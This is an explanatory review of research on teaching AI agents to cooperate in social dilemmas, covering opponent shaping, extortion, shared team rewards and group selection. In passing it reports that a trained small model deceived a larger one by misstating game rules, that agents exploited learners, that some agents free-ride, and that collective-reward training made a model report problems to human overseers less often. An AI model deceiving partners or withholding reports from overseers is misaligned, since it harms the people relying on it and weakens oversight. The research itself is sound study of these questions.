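- A splitting game with hats, books and balls. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. Each player says how many of each item it wants, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims.
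- Trust-and-Split, with ten coins and private information. Each player draws rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Both send a message and then claim coins, and the game reveals hands and claims before the next round.

In self-play with GRPO, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out more cooperative but lost that cooperation during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands truthfully but still claimed all the coins, so honest communication can evidently occur without cooperation.

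One remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both players' payoffs. The researchers trained agents this way too, and then paired agents from different training methods in Trust-and-Split. The table gives average payoffs per round for Qwen-2.5-7B, over eight training runs:

| Agent | Partner | Agent earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | GRPO | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
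| Summed reward | GRPO | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | GRPO | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The highest possible average is 50, when every coin goes to the player who values it more. Agents with summed rewards almost reach this when they play each other, but they keep giving to a partner that gives nothing back. An agent that gave up the coins only when its partner had the winning hand would still earn 25, since it would get half the coins in the rounds it won. These agents earned 17.5, so they must also have given up coins in rounds where they held the winning hand.

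The agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the joint payoff for protection against exploitation. They earned almost as much against a greedy partner as another greedy agent would. Results were similar in the splitting game, where they earned 109.8 each when paired with each other, about 86% of the maximum. Against a partner that always claims everything, they earned 82.0, compared with 68.3 for an agent that always cooperates. Prompting an untrained model to play Tit-for-Tat produced reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma but not robust cooperation in the other two games.

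#### Which parts of the training mattered

The full method had two additions besides the shaping term. One was the group comparison described above. The other was a buffer of past selves: in half the games, on average, the agent played an earlier version of itself, and in the rest the same weights played both seats. The researchers removed each part in turn, with three runs per variant, and measured the agents' average payoff in self-play:

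| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Splitting game | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without past selves | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without group comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the shaping term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Greedy play earns 1, 82.5 and 27.5 in these three games, respectively. Only the shaping term was necessary in all of them. Using past selves made a large difference in the splitting game and hardly any in the other two.

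If β, the strength of the term, is too small, the agents turn greedy, as they do under GRPO. If it is too large, they can increase the shaping term by making their own advantages negative, which defeats the term's purpose. The researchers used a different β for each game, choosing the smallest that reliably moved training away from greed.

#### A new learner as an invader

In another experiment, the researchers tested invasion directly. They froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, set it to low reasoning effort, and trained a much smaller Qwen model against it in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 updates, the small model began to exploit the large one. It sometimes misstated the rules, such as by insisting that scissors beat rock, which made its own value for the coins seem higher. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. The same thing happened in a single run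 against GPT-5 nano.

When the frozen partner was an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the newcomer learned to cooperate because it lost more to retaliation than it gained by defecting. This is good evidence that the partner can resist one selfish learner. But because the partner was frozen, the experiment didn't test whether it would stay reciprocal if its own training continued without the shaping term.

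Two of the eight runs also ended in greedy play. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its own text during generation diverged from those used for the updates, and the text became malformed. These failures may have been numerical rather than strategic. With the same settings on Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 updates. All the games had two players. Training also required access to the partner's rewards, which a developer has in self-play but not when the partner belongs to someone else. The trained agent does not need this access.

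### From extortion to cooperation

Agents can also learn to shape their partners without a special term in the update, if they can watch their partners learn. Meulemans and colleagues let an agent play many games in a row against an independent learner that updated itself between games, and rewarded the agent for the whole series. The partner's learning was then part of the environment that responded to the agent's actions. The agent learned to extort the independent learner, even when it started from pure defection.

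When two extortionists met in these experiments, they came to cooperate, because each makes cooperation the other's most profitable reply. In the simplified game above, an agent with x = 0.5 and y = 0 gives its partner a gradient of 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 towards cooperating. If both agents play this way, both learn to cooperate more.

The training group has to include independent learners as well as learning-aware agents. In mixed groups, agents that started by always defecting learned to cooperate. Mutual defection was no longer an equilibrium, because an agent could always earn more by extorting the independent learners. In groups of only learning-aware agents, every agent kept defecting. They all updated at the same slow pace, so none could observe how its behaviour changed the others.

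The update rule also mattered. An independent learner averages over a batch of games, so any one action has only a small effect on what it learns. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same kind of network with rules that didn't correct for this, the whole group ended up defecting.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues removed the separate class of independent learners in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents were small recurrent networks playing a 100-round donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each agent spent half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which type of partner it had.

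Each agent learned from its own reward alone. Some used an ordinary actor–critic method. Others used a new method in which the agent learns to predict how a game will unfold, simulates the next fifteen rounds, and favours actions with better predicted outcomes. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other under both methods.

They defected under either of two changes. One was to take away the random strategies. The other was to keep them but tell the agent at the start of each episode which strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner. So facing varied partners was not enough. The agents also had to work out from play who they were dealing with. (For the agents that learn by prediction, removing the random strategies also meant changing the data used for their initial training, so that comparison altered two things at once. The actor–critic comparison did not have this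 problem.)

The researchers then built up the process one step at a time.

1. They trained an agent only against the random strategies. It learned to adapt in context, meaning that its behaviour changed during an episode while its weights stayed the same. Faced with a fixed strategy, it moved towards the best response within the episode.
2. They froze this agent, and a newcomer learned to extort it, as described earlier, because its adaptation made it behave like a very fast independent learner. An actor–critic newcomer earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation would have paid.
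3. They trained two of these extortionists against each other. Within each episode, each adapted to the other's pressure by cooperating more, and the weight updates then reinforced this.

In the full mixed pool, all of this happens at once. The random strategies keep the agents adaptable, and adaptable agents can be pushed into cooperating.

The last step was less reliable for the actor–critic agents. They moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. The random strategies were absent at that stage, so keeping them might also have helped to sustain cooperation, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

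### Which kind of diversity helps

The two studies seem to disagree about whether training with diverse partners is enough to produce cooperation. Weis and colleagues found that agents using ordinary reward learning cooperated when trained with a varied pool of partners. But when Piche and colleagues trained agents against a buffer of their past selves without the shaping term, the agents were greedy in every run.

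The most likely explanation is that the two pools reward different behavior. Cooperating scores higher than defecting against only some random strategies. Suppose for simplicity that each strategy depends only on the learner's last move, cooperating with probability x after cooperation and y after defection. With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperating scores higher if x − y is greater than 1/2, which is true of one in eight such strategies when x and y are random. An agent in this pool therefore does better if it tests its partner and adjusts, so always defecting is no longer the best response.

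A buffer of past selves has no such guarantee. Under plain GRPO the agents become greedy, so the buffer fills with greedy agents, and the best response to them is greed. Earlier versions may have been more cooperative, but the best response to them was still to defect unless they also retaliated, so past selves add variety without making reciprocity worth learning. The same explanation fits the groups in which all the agents were learning-aware and the runs in which Weis and colleagues identified the partners, since an agent that already knows its partner has no reason to test it.

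I would not put this more strongly than "likely", to use the word a forecaster would, because the studies differ in other ways.

Weis and colleagues trained small networks from scratch in games of 100 rounds, which leaves plenty of time to test a partner and adjust. Piche and colleagues trained pretrained language models in games of 10 rounds. Neither team tried the other's pool of training partners. Training language models with GRPO against random reciprocal and unreciprocal strategies, with no shaping term, would be a fairly direct test.

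### Does this teach agents to exploit?

These results depend largely on extortion, so such agents may also exploit partners that are easier to take advantage of. The agents trained with Advantage Alignment did exploit unconditional cooperators. In the splitting game, they earned 134.0 and the cooperators earned 102.7, whereas two unconditional cooperators playing each other would have earned about 128 each. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 and the cooperators earned 37.1.

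The shaping term probably didn't cause this exploitation, since any agent that maximises its own payoff gains by defecting against a partner that never retaliates. The plain GRPO agents earned 50.6 and left their partners 17.5, so on this measure they were far more exploitative than the agents trained with shaping.

An independent learner can be extorted because its update has no term that rewards it for steering its partner. The harm varies. In the simplified donation game, the extorted partner earns 0.5, compared with zero under mutual defection. LOLA's partners also did better than under mutual defection. In a game where players must clean a river for apples to grow, Meulemans and colleagues found that their agents left more of the cleaning to independent learners, yet those learners earned more than they did alongside the other agents tested.

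Lee and colleagues report a much harsher case. They trained a neural network to serve as an update rule that adjusts an agent's policy after each match, based on the agent's record of play. When this agent played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an independent learner, each player at first cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end, the independent learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent with the learned rule in 16.4%. Under the game's standard payoffs, the independent learner earns at most about 0.6 per round at those rates, less than the 1 it would earn from mutual defection. The agent exploited the independent learner by continually changing its policy. When the researchers replayed the games with the agent's policy fixed at its final version from the first match, the independent learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

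When paired with a copy of itself, the same agent cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds, so a developer who tested it only in self-play would see an almost perfect cooperator. The reward also helped produce this cooperation, because Lee and colleagues credited both agents with the average of their two payoffs during self-play, which made up 40% of the initial training mix.

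## Sharing rewards across a team

Opponent shaping changes how an agent learns from its reward. A developer who controls the training can also change the reward itself by including other agents' payoffs. In the donation game, the reward then includes the benefit b to the partner, which an independent learner's reward leaves out.

Suppose that an agent's reward is its own payoff plus w times its partner's payoff. Each act of cooperation then changes the reward by wb − c, whatever the partner does, so cooperating pays if

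w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, any weight above 1/3 is enough. This holds even in a single round, so the agents don't need memory or a high discount factor. Some studies instead put weight 1 − w on the agent's own payoff and w on its partner's, which makes the threshold c/(b + c), or 1/4 in this example.

Teams often go further and give every member the average payoff of all n members. Cooperating once with a teammate adds (b − c)/n to that average, which is positive because b is greater than c. More generally, any action that raises the team's total payoff also raises the acting agent's reward, so the dilemma within the team disappears.

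*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether language models respond to a threshold of this kind. An agent could answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and a further k to uncover a hidden danger to its partner. Uncovering the danger earned the team a reward of 1, of which the agent received a share α. Helping therefore increased the agent's own reward if α was above 0.35 + k, but it increased the team's total reward whenever k was below 0.65.

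The models read these payoffs in a prompt and were not trained on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from never helping when it would lose 0.05 by doing so to always helping when it would gain 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the break-even point. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping would not have benefited it, even though it calculated the payoffs correctly.

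### Why large teams learn more slowly

Rewarding each agent with the team's average score removes the reason to defect, but it also makes each agent's own effect on the reward harder to detect. In a simple example, each of n agents decides in every round whether to give up 1 point so that a teammate gains 3, and everyone receives the team's average score. Each agent cooperates half the time, independently of the others, and nothing else affects the reward.

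An agent's own choice moves the average reward by 2/n, while its teammates' choices add noise with a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/n. To find out whether cooperation helps, the agent has to compare its rewards after cooperating with those after defecting. The expected difference is twice its standard error once the agent has tried each action 2(n − 1) times.

| | n = 2 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the agent's own choice | 1 | 0.1 |
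| Noise from teammates' choices | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Rounds needed | 4 | 76 |

The team of 20 needs 19 times as many rounds. Paying everyone the team's total instead of its average would not help, because it would enlarge the effect and the noise equally. Noise of a fixed size, such as errors by a program that grades the team's output, widens the gap between the teams. If this were the only noise, the number of rounds would grow with n², so the larger team would need 100 times as many. But teammates add less noise once they settle into fixed habits, so the problem is greatest early in training.

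In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) proved that the information in an average team reward falls to zero as the team grows. They also proved that, in some environments, a larger team makes an agent more likely to get a reward for useful work that brings no reward by itself.

In the simplest test, agents could collect a reward at one location only after one of them had visited another location, which gave no reward. A single Q-learner earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%, but adding more agents brought diminishing returns. Another test used Cleanup, a game in which agents clean a river and pick apples. Teams of two and four did best. In a team of four, two agents cleaned different halves of the river. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them mostly covered the same stretch.

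Each of these experiments had a single team that shared all rewards, so a conflict of interest can't explain the decline. Crowding might explain part of it in Cleanup, where more agents competed for space and apples on the same map.

### Agents that stop contributing

In an ordinary public goods game, a free-rider gains by keeping its contribution. When every agent receives the team's average reward, a free-rider gains nothing, yet some agents still do very little. One explanation is weak credit assignment, since an idle agent receives the same reward as its teammates and can hardly detect what its own effort would add. Its effort may also add nothing if a teammate already does the whole task. And if an untrained agent's contributions do more harm than good at first, it learns from the shared reward to stay inactive and then gets little practice.

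The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists such "lazy" agents among five recurring failures in training language-model teams. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) studied the problem in ReMA, a method that trains one agent to plan and another to carry out the reasoning. It measured how much each agent's steps changed the reasoning that followed. After training, the reasoning agent had much less influence than the planner, an imbalance that the untrained pair did not show. Instructions that discouraged trivial answers only partly corrected this.

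An agent may have little influence because it is free-riding or because the team has divided its work unevenly for good reasons. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) separates the two by looking at the team's total output. In a version of Cleanup with five language-model agents, fewer agents doing the cleaning could mean either specialisation or free-riding. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept total cleaning high between the second and fifth trials, and their returns held steady or rose, which suggests specialisation. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned noticeably less and had lower returns, which suggests free-riding. Each model had only three runs, and the comparison does not show what effect a shared training reward would have had.

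### Joint rewards for language models

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAGRPO, which extends GRPO to teams of language models. Each joint attempt gets one score, and every model learns from that score.

In the coding task, one small model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, without communicating. The researchers chose problems that two programmers could divide. On these, the untrained pair passed 40.1% of the tests and the trained pair passed 71.2%, compared with 66.7% for a single larger model fine-tuned on the same data. In the writing task, two models learned to produce a short and a detailed summary that fitted together. The scoring relied on crude features such as length, shared vocabulary and the number of transition words.

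Neither task contains a social dilemma, because the models share a reward and one can't gain at the other's expense. Liu and colleagues state that none of the agents is self-interested. Their results show that a joint reward can teach two models to coordinate, but not whether the models would still cooperate if one could gain by defecting.

Joint rewards can also work for larger teams. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a manager and up to eight specialists. Every agent's output received the same collective credit, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

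This is consistent with the calculation for a team of 20, because the training differed in two ways that reduce noise. All the agents used the same weights, so each attempt by a team of nine gave nine samples of one policy. The extra samples cancel the disadvantage of a larger team under the assumptions of the earlier example. The batches were also large, with 200 groups of 16 attempts at first and up to 900 groups later.

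The agents also did not become lazy in any obvious way, since the share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. But the gain from working as a team was modest. Eight specialists raised the trained model's score by 3.6 points on average, and a single agent achieved about four fifths of that gain when it could write as much text as the whole team.

### Smaller teams and mixed rewards

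Developers can also limit the problem by sharing rewards among fewer agents. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) divided six agents in Cleanup into teams. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than a single team of six, and agents on their own earned the least. With three teams, however, one team typically picked apples while the other two supplied the cleaners, so a team could still free-ride on the others.

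In another experiment, 30 agents played single rounds of a donation game with random partners and could see which team a partner belonged to. When an agent cooperates with an outsider, its team loses c and the benefit b goes to another team, so the team reward favours defection. With five teams of six, b = 2 and c = 1, the agents learned to cooperate with teammates and defect against outsiders, but with b = 5 they cooperated with both.

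The researchers compare this with a formula in which cooperation pays if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c), which is 1/3 when b = 5. The formula assumes teammates don't share payoffs from games with outsiders, but the experiments averaged all payoffs within the team. Full averaging lowers the threshold to c/b, or 1/5, which equals the chance of meeting a teammate when there are five teams. An agent that ignored team labels would therefore have no reason to defect. But the agents could see the labels, so cooperating with outsiders still reduced their rewards.

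Weak credit assignment may have helped that cooperation persist. Cooperating with an outsider lowered a six-agent team's average payoff by only 1/6, while a larger b made the other payoffs in that average noisier. The neural networks may also have carried over what they had learned with teammates, where cooperation was worth more at b = 5. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

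Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, then mixed three rewards: the agent's own payoff, its team's average and the average of everyone. They tried 21 mixtures in Cleanup with three teams of two and ran each mixture eight times. These are four of the results:

| Weight on own / team / everyone | Average reward | Usual division of labour |
|---|---|---|
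| 0 / 0 / 1 | 230.3 | Four clean, two pick apples |
| 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 | 305.5 | Two clean, four pick apples |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 249.8 | Fewer than two clean full-time |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 299.4 | Two clean, four pick apples |

When the agents shared all their rewards, the cleaners received so much from the two apple pickers that they had little reason to try picking apples themselves. A small weight on their own payoff gave them a reason, and the group earned 33% more. Too much weight made them neglect the river again.

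The right mixture depends on the size of the group. If an agent's reward puts weight ψ on its own payoff and ω on the average of n agents, an act of cooperation changes the reward by

ω(b − c)/n − ψc.

As the group grows, the cost to the agent stays the same but its share of the benefit shrinks. With b = 3, c = 1, ψ = 0.2 and ω = 0.8, cooperating raises an agent's reward only in groups of fewer than eight. In donation games with 25 agents, Radke and colleagues found that agents with a weight of 0.2 on their own payoff cooperated more when most of the remaining weight went to their team rather than to everyone. This fits the formula, since the teams had only five members.

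More recent work also supports mixing shared and individual rewards. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) combined each agent's own harvest with a shared reward learned from ranked examples of group behaviour. In a game with four agents and three apple trees, agents trained on this combination ate more apples in total and ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents trained on their own harvest alone. The researchers had picked this reward from 27 configurations in a smaller game and designed its features by hand.

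### Agents that exchange incentives

Agents can also share rewards by adjusting one another's, without a central average. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, DRIVE, in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. An agent whose reward is at least as good as it expected reports that reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported figure from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The method adds the lowest reply to the first agent's reward and makes the opposite adjustment for the neighbour.

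Suppose one agent always defects and its partner always cooperates, with b = 3 and c = 1. The defector reports 3. The cooperator's average is −1, so it replies with −4. The defector ends up with −1 and the cooperator with 3, so they have swapped payoffs. Altmann and colleagues prove that this swap makes cooperation the better action in any prisoner's dilemma.

The proof assumes that the victim's average already reflects the exploitation. If the pair has cooperated for a long time and one agent defects once, the victim's average is still close to 2. The victim's reply is then about −1, and the defector ends up with about 2, the same as if it had cooperated. The method therefore deters repeated defection but hardly penalises a single defection.

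DRIVE was tested in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game and a harvesting game with 12 agents, with all rewards made to grow, shrink, jump or oscillate during training. DRIVE kept cooperation high, apart from brief dips when the oscillation brought the rewards close to zero. Cooperation usually fell under an older method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value.

"Changing rewards" here means only multiplying all agents' payoffs by the same number or adding the same amount to them, which leaves c/b unchanged. A fixed sharing weight w would also be robust to these changes, because its threshold depends only on c/b. DRIVE should have an advantage when c/b changes. If c/b rose from 1/3 to 1/2, a weight of 0.4 would no longer be enough, while the swap would still favour cooperation. The proof covers this case, but the experiments did not test it.

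A change that affects only one agent could cause losses even when nobody defects. If one agent's payoffs doubled, it would earn 4 from mutual cooperation while its partner earned 2. The partner would reply with −2, and the first agent would lose at least that much.

DRIVE also depends on honest reports. In the researchers' analysis of two players, a defector that doesn't report its reward keeps the full 3. They argue that not reporting brings no stable advantage, because the agent gives up later adjustments in its favour. But a purely selfish agent would still prefer 3 to −1, so someone has to enforce the protocol. If no agent follows it, mutual defection becomes an equilibrium again.

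### When the sharing stops

Sharing changes an agent's incentives only while it is in force. If a developer returns to individual rewards, w falls to zero and each act of cooperation again lowers the agent's reward by c. Sharing also does not protect agents against outsiders, as seen when the language models trained on summed rewards met greedy partners.

One reply is that cooperation can outlast the shared reward as a habit. Removing the reward does not change the agent's weights. Later training directly weakens the habit only if the agent tries defecting and earns more by it, which is impossible in many tasks. Even in a dilemma, where defecting earns more, near-full cooperation may decline slowly at first.

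The closest evidence for such a habit is that Radke and colleagues found agents cooperating with outsiders at b = 5. This evidence is weak because the agents were still receiving the team reward, and they defected against outsiders at b = 2.

The results from Zarov and colleagues are less encouraging. Training on collective rewards did not make their model uniformly more cooperative in separate tests of collective action, where its behaviour varied with incentives and enforcement. The model also became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three scenarios, although it almost never took part in the harmful actions. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they didn't isolate the cause. If they are right, later training may have to reward cooperation, as well as avoid rewarding defection, to preserve a cooperative habit.

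Some language models may stop cooperating without any further training. In a test where its partner followed a script, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped helping as soon as the prompt gave it too small a share of the team prize. Claude Fable 5 looked more like a habitual helper in that test. But when Malenfant let the models play the full game, Fable's rate of helping fell from 55.6% when helping was free to zero when it cost 0.40.

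## Selection between groups

Instead of sharing rewards, a developer can change which agents the training procedure copies. Copying the highest scorers within each group favours defectors, because a defector earns more than the cooperators in its group. Group selection copies agents, or parts of agents, according to how well their whole group did. Cooperators can then spread even though they earn less than the defectors in their own group.

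### How cooperators can lose in every group and still spread

Suppose there are two groups of ten agents, one with 8 cooperators and one with 2. An agent's fitness is the average number of copies it leaves in the next generation. Here it is 1, plus 3 times the share of cooperators in the agent's group, minus 1 if the agent cooperates.

| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
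| Share of cooperators before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Copies per cooperator | 2.4 | 0.6 | |
| Copies per defector | 3.4 | 1.6 | |
| Cooperators among the copies | 19.2 of 26 | 1.2 of 14 | 20.4 of 40 |
| Share of cooperators after | 74% | 9% | 51% |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups. But the first group, which holds most of the cooperators, grows to 26 agents while the second grows only to 14, so the cooperators' share of all agents rises slightly.

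The Price equation separates these two effects. In the form that *The Price Equation Program* gives, the change in the overall share of cooperators is

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp),

where p is the share of cooperators in a group and w is the group's average fitness divided by the population's average. The covariance is the change between groups, and it is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* treats this term as the formal definition of group selection. The other term averages the changes inside the groups, with more weight on groups that grow faster. In the example, w is 1.3 for the first group and 0.7 for the second. The change between groups is +9 percentage points and the change within groups is −8.

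A group's average fitness in this game is 1 + 2p. If V is the variance of p between groups, the two terms become

between groups: 2V/(1 + 2p̄)

within groups: −[p̄(1 − p̄) − V]/(1 + 2p̄).

Their sum is positive if V is more than a third of p̄(1 − p̄), the total variation in the population. Cooperators therefore spread only if more than a third of the variation lies between groups. At the start, 36% of it lies between the two groups, which is just enough. For other benefits and costs, the required fraction is c/b.

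The gain does not last if the groups simply keep growing under the same rule:

| Generation | Variation between groups | Change between groups | Change within groups | Cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | +9.0 | −8.0 | 51.0% |
| 2 | 39% | +9.6 | −7.6 | 53.0% |
| 3 | 27% | +6.5 | −8.9 | 50.6% |
| 4 | 12% | +2.9 | −11.0 | 42.5% |

By the fourth generation, the second group is almost all defectors and makes up only a tenth of the population. Nearly everyone is in the first group, which has no comparable group left to outgrow and where defectors keep spreading.

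Shuffling agents into new random groups would not fix this. With random groups of n agents, only about 1/n of the variation is between groups, or 10% for groups of ten. This fraction exceeds c/b only if b/n is greater than c. In that case a cooperator gains more from its own contribution than it gives up, so there is no dilemma. To renew the differences between groups, the procedure has to group similar agents, for instance by matching cooperators with each other or by forming each new group from copies of a single agent.

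### How many groups, and how large

In 2006, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak derived a simple condition for a population whose groups grow and split. With m groups of at most n agents, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > 1 + n/m.

In the model described in *Group selection and kin selection* (Lehmann, Keller and colleagues, 2007), one agent from the whole population leaves a copy at each step, and agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen. The copy usually stays in the same group. When a group outgrows its limit, it occasionally splits in two, and a random group then disappears to make room. If it doesn't split, a random member of the group disappears instead. Defectors leave more copies than the cooperators in their group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and so split more often.

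The formula assumes that payoffs have only a small effect on copying, that n and m are large, and that splits and migration are so rare that each group has become all cooperators or all defectors by the time it splits. For small populations without migration, the exact condition has m − 2 in place of m. The table applies both versions to 100 agents. Its last column comes from *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (Böttcher and Nagler, 2016), in which groups with low average payoffs are more likely to disappear.

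| | 1 + n/m | Exact condition | Weak groups disappear more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 groups of 5 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 10 groups of 10 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.59 |
| 5 groups of 20 | 5 | 7.67 | 3.86 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours cooperation in ten groups of ten but not in five groups of twenty, even if weak groups disappear more often. Migration raises the ratio b/c that cooperation needs. The simple formula adds the average number of migrants per split to the threshold, so an average of one migrant per split raises it from 2 to 3 for ten groups of ten.

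"Favours" here means only that a single cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over the population than an agent whose behaviour made no difference to its payoff. In a population of 100, such an agent's chance is 1%, and a lone cooperator would still usually disappear.

Lehmann and colleagues derive the same condition from kin selection, the theory that helping spreads when it benefits relatives. In this model, the members of a group all descend from one ancestor by the time groups compete, so a cooperator's help goes to copies of itself. *Price's equation made clear* treats kin selection and group selection as different descriptions of a single process. Under either theory, cooperation spreads in a population of trained agents only if the agents that benefit from a cooperator are more likely than average to be cooperators themselves.

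### How strong the competition has to be

Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, treat the strength of competition between groups as a separate setting, λ. Their model has infinitely many large groups. Within each group, cooperators decline according to the replicator equation. Meanwhile, groups with above-average payoffs replace other groups with copies of themselves, at a rate proportional to λ. In the donation game, cooperation survives if

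λ > θc/(b − c).

The numerator contains what an agent gains by defecting among cooperators, and the denominator is what a group gains if all its members cooperate instead of all defecting. θ describes the starting population. It is 1 if every mix of cooperators and defectors is equally common, and higher if groups close to full cooperation are rarer. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, the threshold is 0.5.

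Groups close to full cooperation matter so much because their cooperation declines most slowly. Under the replicator equation, defectors spread at a rate proportional to their share of the group, so a group with very few of them stays cooperative for a long time and keeps producing copies of itself. If no group starts near full cooperation, all groups eventually turn to defection, however strong the competition between them.

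Passing the threshold does not restore the full benefit of cooperation. In the long run, the average payoff is

(b − c) − θc/λ.

With the same numbers, agents earn 0 at λ = 0.5, 1 at λ = 1 and 1.8 at λ = 5, compared with 2 under full cooperation. Defectors keep arising within the copied groups, and competition between groups removes them only after they appear.

In some games, even unlimited competition between groups does not produce the highest possible average payoff. Suppose that two cooperators who meet each lose 1.5 because their efforts overlap. With b = 3 and c = 1, a group does best when two thirds of its members cooperate, which gives an average payoff of 0.67. A group of only cooperators earns 0.5. As λ grows without limit, the population's average approaches 0.5, and the groups settle at one third cooperators, which also earns 0.5. Groups cannot stay at the best mix because defectors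 spread in them. The population depends on copies of almost fully cooperative groups, so the payoff of those groups limits the population's average. Cooney and colleagues call this limit the shadow of lower-level selection.

Competition between groups sustains cooperation more easily when a mechanism within the groups also favours it. Suppose an agent meets a partner of its own type with probability 0.4 and a random group member otherwise. Without competition between groups, this assortment sustains cooperation only if b/c is above 2.5. Competition alone, with λ = θ, requires b/c to be above 2. Together they require b/c to be above only about 1.43, so cooperation can survive at b/c = 1.8, where neither mechanism would be enough alone.

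### Selecting a reward function by group success

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Wang, Hughes and colleagues brought selection between groups into deep reinforcement learning. They used two five-player games, Cleanup and Harvest. Cleanup is the river-cleaning game from the team experiments. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking them too fast destroys the supply. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

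Each agent had a policy network that chose its actions. An agent could also have a reward network, a very small neural network that added an internal reward to the agent's own score. The reward network took as input how well each of the five players had recently done, so it could make an agent value or dislike the success of others.

Reinforcement learning adjusted each policy within and across episodes to earn more of the combined reward. A slower evolutionary procedure copied successful networks and made small random changes to the reward networks. The procedure drew five agents from a population of 50 for each episode of 1,000 steps.

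The researchers compared two ways of selecting reward networks. With individual networks, each agent had its own, and the procedure copied the networks of agents that scored well. With shared networks, all five players in an episode used the same reward network, drawn from a separate population. The procedure then evaluated policies by individual score and reward networks by the group's total score.

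They also compared random matching with matching by cooperativeness, which grouped agents of similar rank. They ranked agents in Cleanup by how much each had cleaned in its last episode, and in Harvest by how far each agent's score fell below the average.

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total score near 0 | Total score near 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | No improvement | No improvement |
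| Individual | Random | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| Individual | By cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Very high | Very high |

Agents in Harvest get a total of 400 when they all pick apples as fast as they can. The shared networks did about as well as an earlier internal reward that researchers designed by hand to make agents dislike inequality.

The Price equation helps to explain the pattern. An individual reward network that makes its agent clean the river benefits all five players equally, but that agent loses time for picking apples. Selection on individual scores therefore works against the network when agents are matched at random. Matching agents by cooperativeness groups cleaners together, so more of the variation lies between groups.

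A shared network removes the problem more directly. All players in an episode have the same reward network, so none can gain from having a more selfish one than its partners. All variation in reward networks is therefore between groups, and the within-group term is zero. Random changes to the networks also continually create new differences.

Matching without a reward network achieved nothing, which suggests that agents needed both favourable partners and a reward that made cooperation worth learning within an episode, since the benefits of cleaning come only later and go mostly to others. The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, finding other players' success rewarding was enough, whereas Harvest seemed to require a more complex rule that discouraged overuse.

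Networks that took players' expected future rewards as input, instead of the rewards they had recently received, generally did worse and were less stable. This is probably because agents must learn to predict their rewards before that input is useful.

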